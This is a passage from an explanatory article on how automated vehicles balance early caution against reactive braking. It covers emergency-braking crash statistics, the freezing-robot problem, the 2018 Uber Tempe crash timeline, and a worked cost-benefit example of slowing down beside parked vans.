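| Reduction in crashes for equipped cars | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% | 10.0% |

Halving rear-end crashes is impressive for a purely reactive system, and the reduction is slightly larger in newer cars. The true benefit may be larger still, because the researchers knew which cars had the system but not whether drivers had switched it off. But every equipped car also had a collision warning, which must account for some of the reduction.

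The PARTS result for pedestrians is much weaker, a reduction of 8.5 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.6 to 13.2 per cent. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the American road safety research institute IIHS, had earlier found a reduction of 27 per cent. PARTS also counts cyclists and people on scooters, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

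Streetsblog USA (2022) reports that, in IIHS's results, pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by about 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent on lit roads after dark. But on unlit roads at night, IIHS found no difference between cars with and without the system. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

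PARTS found no significant effect of light on automatic braking for pedestrians, but it may have had too few cases to detect one. It had far more data on braking behind other vehicles, and its report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that those systems were less effective in the dark and in bad weather. Reactive braking seems to work best where detection is easiest. A car that slowed on unlit roads would give its sensors more time, but these studies did not measure how many crashes that would prevent.

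### Why crash rates don't settle it

The emergency braking figures measure how much a fast-reacting system helps a human driver, who may also be anticipating trouble, so they don't compare reaction with anticipation. Robotaxi crash rates don't either, because the same car does both when it slows down near schools and brakes hard for people who step out. Its crash rate also depends on its sensors, its routes and the behaviour of everyone around it. When a precaution works, there is usually nothing to record, as when the car slows beside a van and nobody appears.

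A company could isolate the effect of one precaution by switching it on and off at random in otherwise identical cars. Suppose its fleet has one injury crash per million miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the precaution halves this rate, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the fleet would need about 47 million miles with the precaution and as many without. If the precaution cut the rate by only a tenth, the fleet would need about 1.5 billion miles with it and as many without. Switching off a precaution that engineers believe works also raises an ethical problem.

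Near-misses are more common than crashes, so counting them would be quicker. Mattas and colleagues point out that the two tend to rise and fall together for human drivers, but that automated vehicles may change this relationship.

### A robot with nowhere to go

Acting early can leave a robot with no acceptable way forward. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot's planner rates every path forward through a crowd as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

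Suppose two people with a 3-metre gap between them are walking towards a robot. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and will reach them in four seconds. If the planner allows for each person to move sideways into the gap at up to 0.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by a metre every second and is too narrow for the robot after 2.4 seconds. The planner therefore finds no safe path, although in practice two people rarely close a gap in front of an approaching robot. In a busy station there are always more people behind them, so the robot may stand still for a long time.

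Better prediction helps here. If the robot could be sure that neither person would drift faster than 0.2 m/s, 1.4 metres of the gap would remain, which is enough. But in a dense crowd, there might be no wide enough gap even if the robot could perfectly predict where people would walk without it there. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it accounts for this cooperation when predicting how people will move.

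The drawback is that the robot's safety then depends partly on people making way. Relying on them is reasonable for a slow, light robot that can stop within a few centimetres of someone looking at a phone, but much riskier for a car.

### Braking for nothing

Most overcautious systems don't freeze completely. They brake or swerve when they don't need to, as the estimation-aware filter described earlier often did.

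On a road, the danger of needless braking depends largely on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 15 metres apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver behind hits it at a relative speed of about 32 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the driver behind has plenty of room to stop. So a car that slows gently and early may endanger the traffic behind it less than one that waits and then has to brake hard.

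Counts of rear-end crashes alone don't show whether automated vehicles brake needlessly. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the Uber crash in Tempe, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The test vehicles may have often braked unexpectedly, but they may also have been hit while waiting at traffic lights, and the report doesn't give the causes.

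### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Action suppression, the one-second hold on braking described earlier, was meant to avoid reacting to false alarms, but it made this crash worse. The final report shows how it combined with errors in perception and prediction.

| Time before impact | Label and predicted path |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle, stationary |
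| 3.9 s | Vehicle, moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle, moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but whenever the software changed her label, it discarded the record of her movement. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

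1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than the software allowed, so it suppressed braking for one second without warning the operator. It then checked whether its maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision. It could not, and the car hit her at 39 mph. In such cases, the software was designed to alert the operator and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

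If the car had braked at 7 m/s², starting 0.2 seconds after it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 24 mph, with over 60 per cent less energy. This estimate ignores a separate limit on how quickly the braking could build up. The car would also have reached her later, giving her more time to get clear.

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that she was distracted by her phone. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors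 worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the impact. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Acting early could have helped even without the right label. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and the software had already reclassified the object three times. If the car had begun braking then at a comfortable 2 m/s², it would have reached the crossing point about a second later and at 23 mph. A person walks well over a metre in a second, so the pedestrian might have been out of its path by then. But the car would also have had to slow down for every other object with an unstable label, and with software as unreliable as Uber's,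 there could have been many.

### The case for waiting

Olleja and colleagues argue that a competent driver would not brake for every small sideways movement in the next lane just because it might lead to a collision several seconds later. Most such movements are harmless, and a driver who waits a moment will usually find out whether one is dangerous. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment for much the same reason.

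Mattas and colleagues agree that a driver-assistance system should intervene only in an emergency, but they argue that an automated car must also drive defensively because it is responsible for avoiding emergencies as well as responding to them. The driver can anticipate danger in a car with automatic emergency braking, and the pilot can do so in an aircraft with Auto GCAS, but a robotaxi has nobody else to do this.

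The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because early action can be made less wasteful. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as how soon the other car would cross into the lane. A model with that measure could ignore a slow drift 58 metres ahead and still respond quickly to a swerve. Better sensing would also help, because in the example with the 11-centimetre threshold, an error of 10 centimetres a second in the measured drift could nearly trigger the fuzzy model by itself.

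A car can also put off the decision while keeping both options open, as in contingency planning. In the earlier side-road example, slowing gently for one second until the other driver's intention was clear delayed the car by only about 0.3 seconds. This works when the uncertainty will soon be resolved. It works less well for a row of parked vans, where the car faces the same uncertainty again at each van.

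### What is it worth to slow down?

Suppose a car can see 8 metres ahead as it passes a parked van. At 30 km/h it would hit a person who stepped out at that distance at about 18 km/h, as calculated earlier. At 20 km/h it would stop in time. Slowing down is worthwhile if

p × H > c,

where p is the chance that someone steps out at the critical moment, H is the harm avoided if they do, and c is the cost of slowing down each time.

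The values in this example are invented. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h for 20 metres, with gentle braking and acceleration, adds about 1.7 seconds to a trip. If two cars are following, the total delay for all three is about 5 seconds, which is worth 2.5 cents at $18 an hour. A one in 10 million chance of a rear-end collision costing $50,000 adds half a cent, so c is 3 cents. If H is $300,000, slowing down is worthwhile whenever p is more than one in 10 million.

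| Chance that someone steps out | Expected harm avoided | Cost of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $3.00 | $0.03 |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| 1 in 10 million | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $0.0003 | $0.03 |

A school at drop-off time, as in Santa Monica, might belong in the first row, and an industrial estate at midnight in the last. A car that slowed for 300 parked vehicles a day would lose about eight and a half minutes. That delay matters to a taxi company, but it is minor compared with a serious injury.

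If the car brakes so abruptly that the chance of a rear-end collision rises to one in 100,000, the cost of slowing goes up to 52.5 cents, and slowing pays only if p is above about one in 570,000. Slowing further, from 20 to 10 km/h, would take more time and prevent no further harm unless people can appear less than 8 metres away.

Nobody knows p for a particular van, but the car should still take it into account. If p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million, the average is about one in 2 million, which is high enough to justify slowing down even though the lower figure alone would not justify it. A system that uses only its single most likely estimate would get this wrong half the time.

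A single dollar total also doesn't show how delay and risk are divided among people. The passengers and the drivers following the car lose a few seconds, while the person behind the van bears nearly all the risk and has no say in the car's speed.
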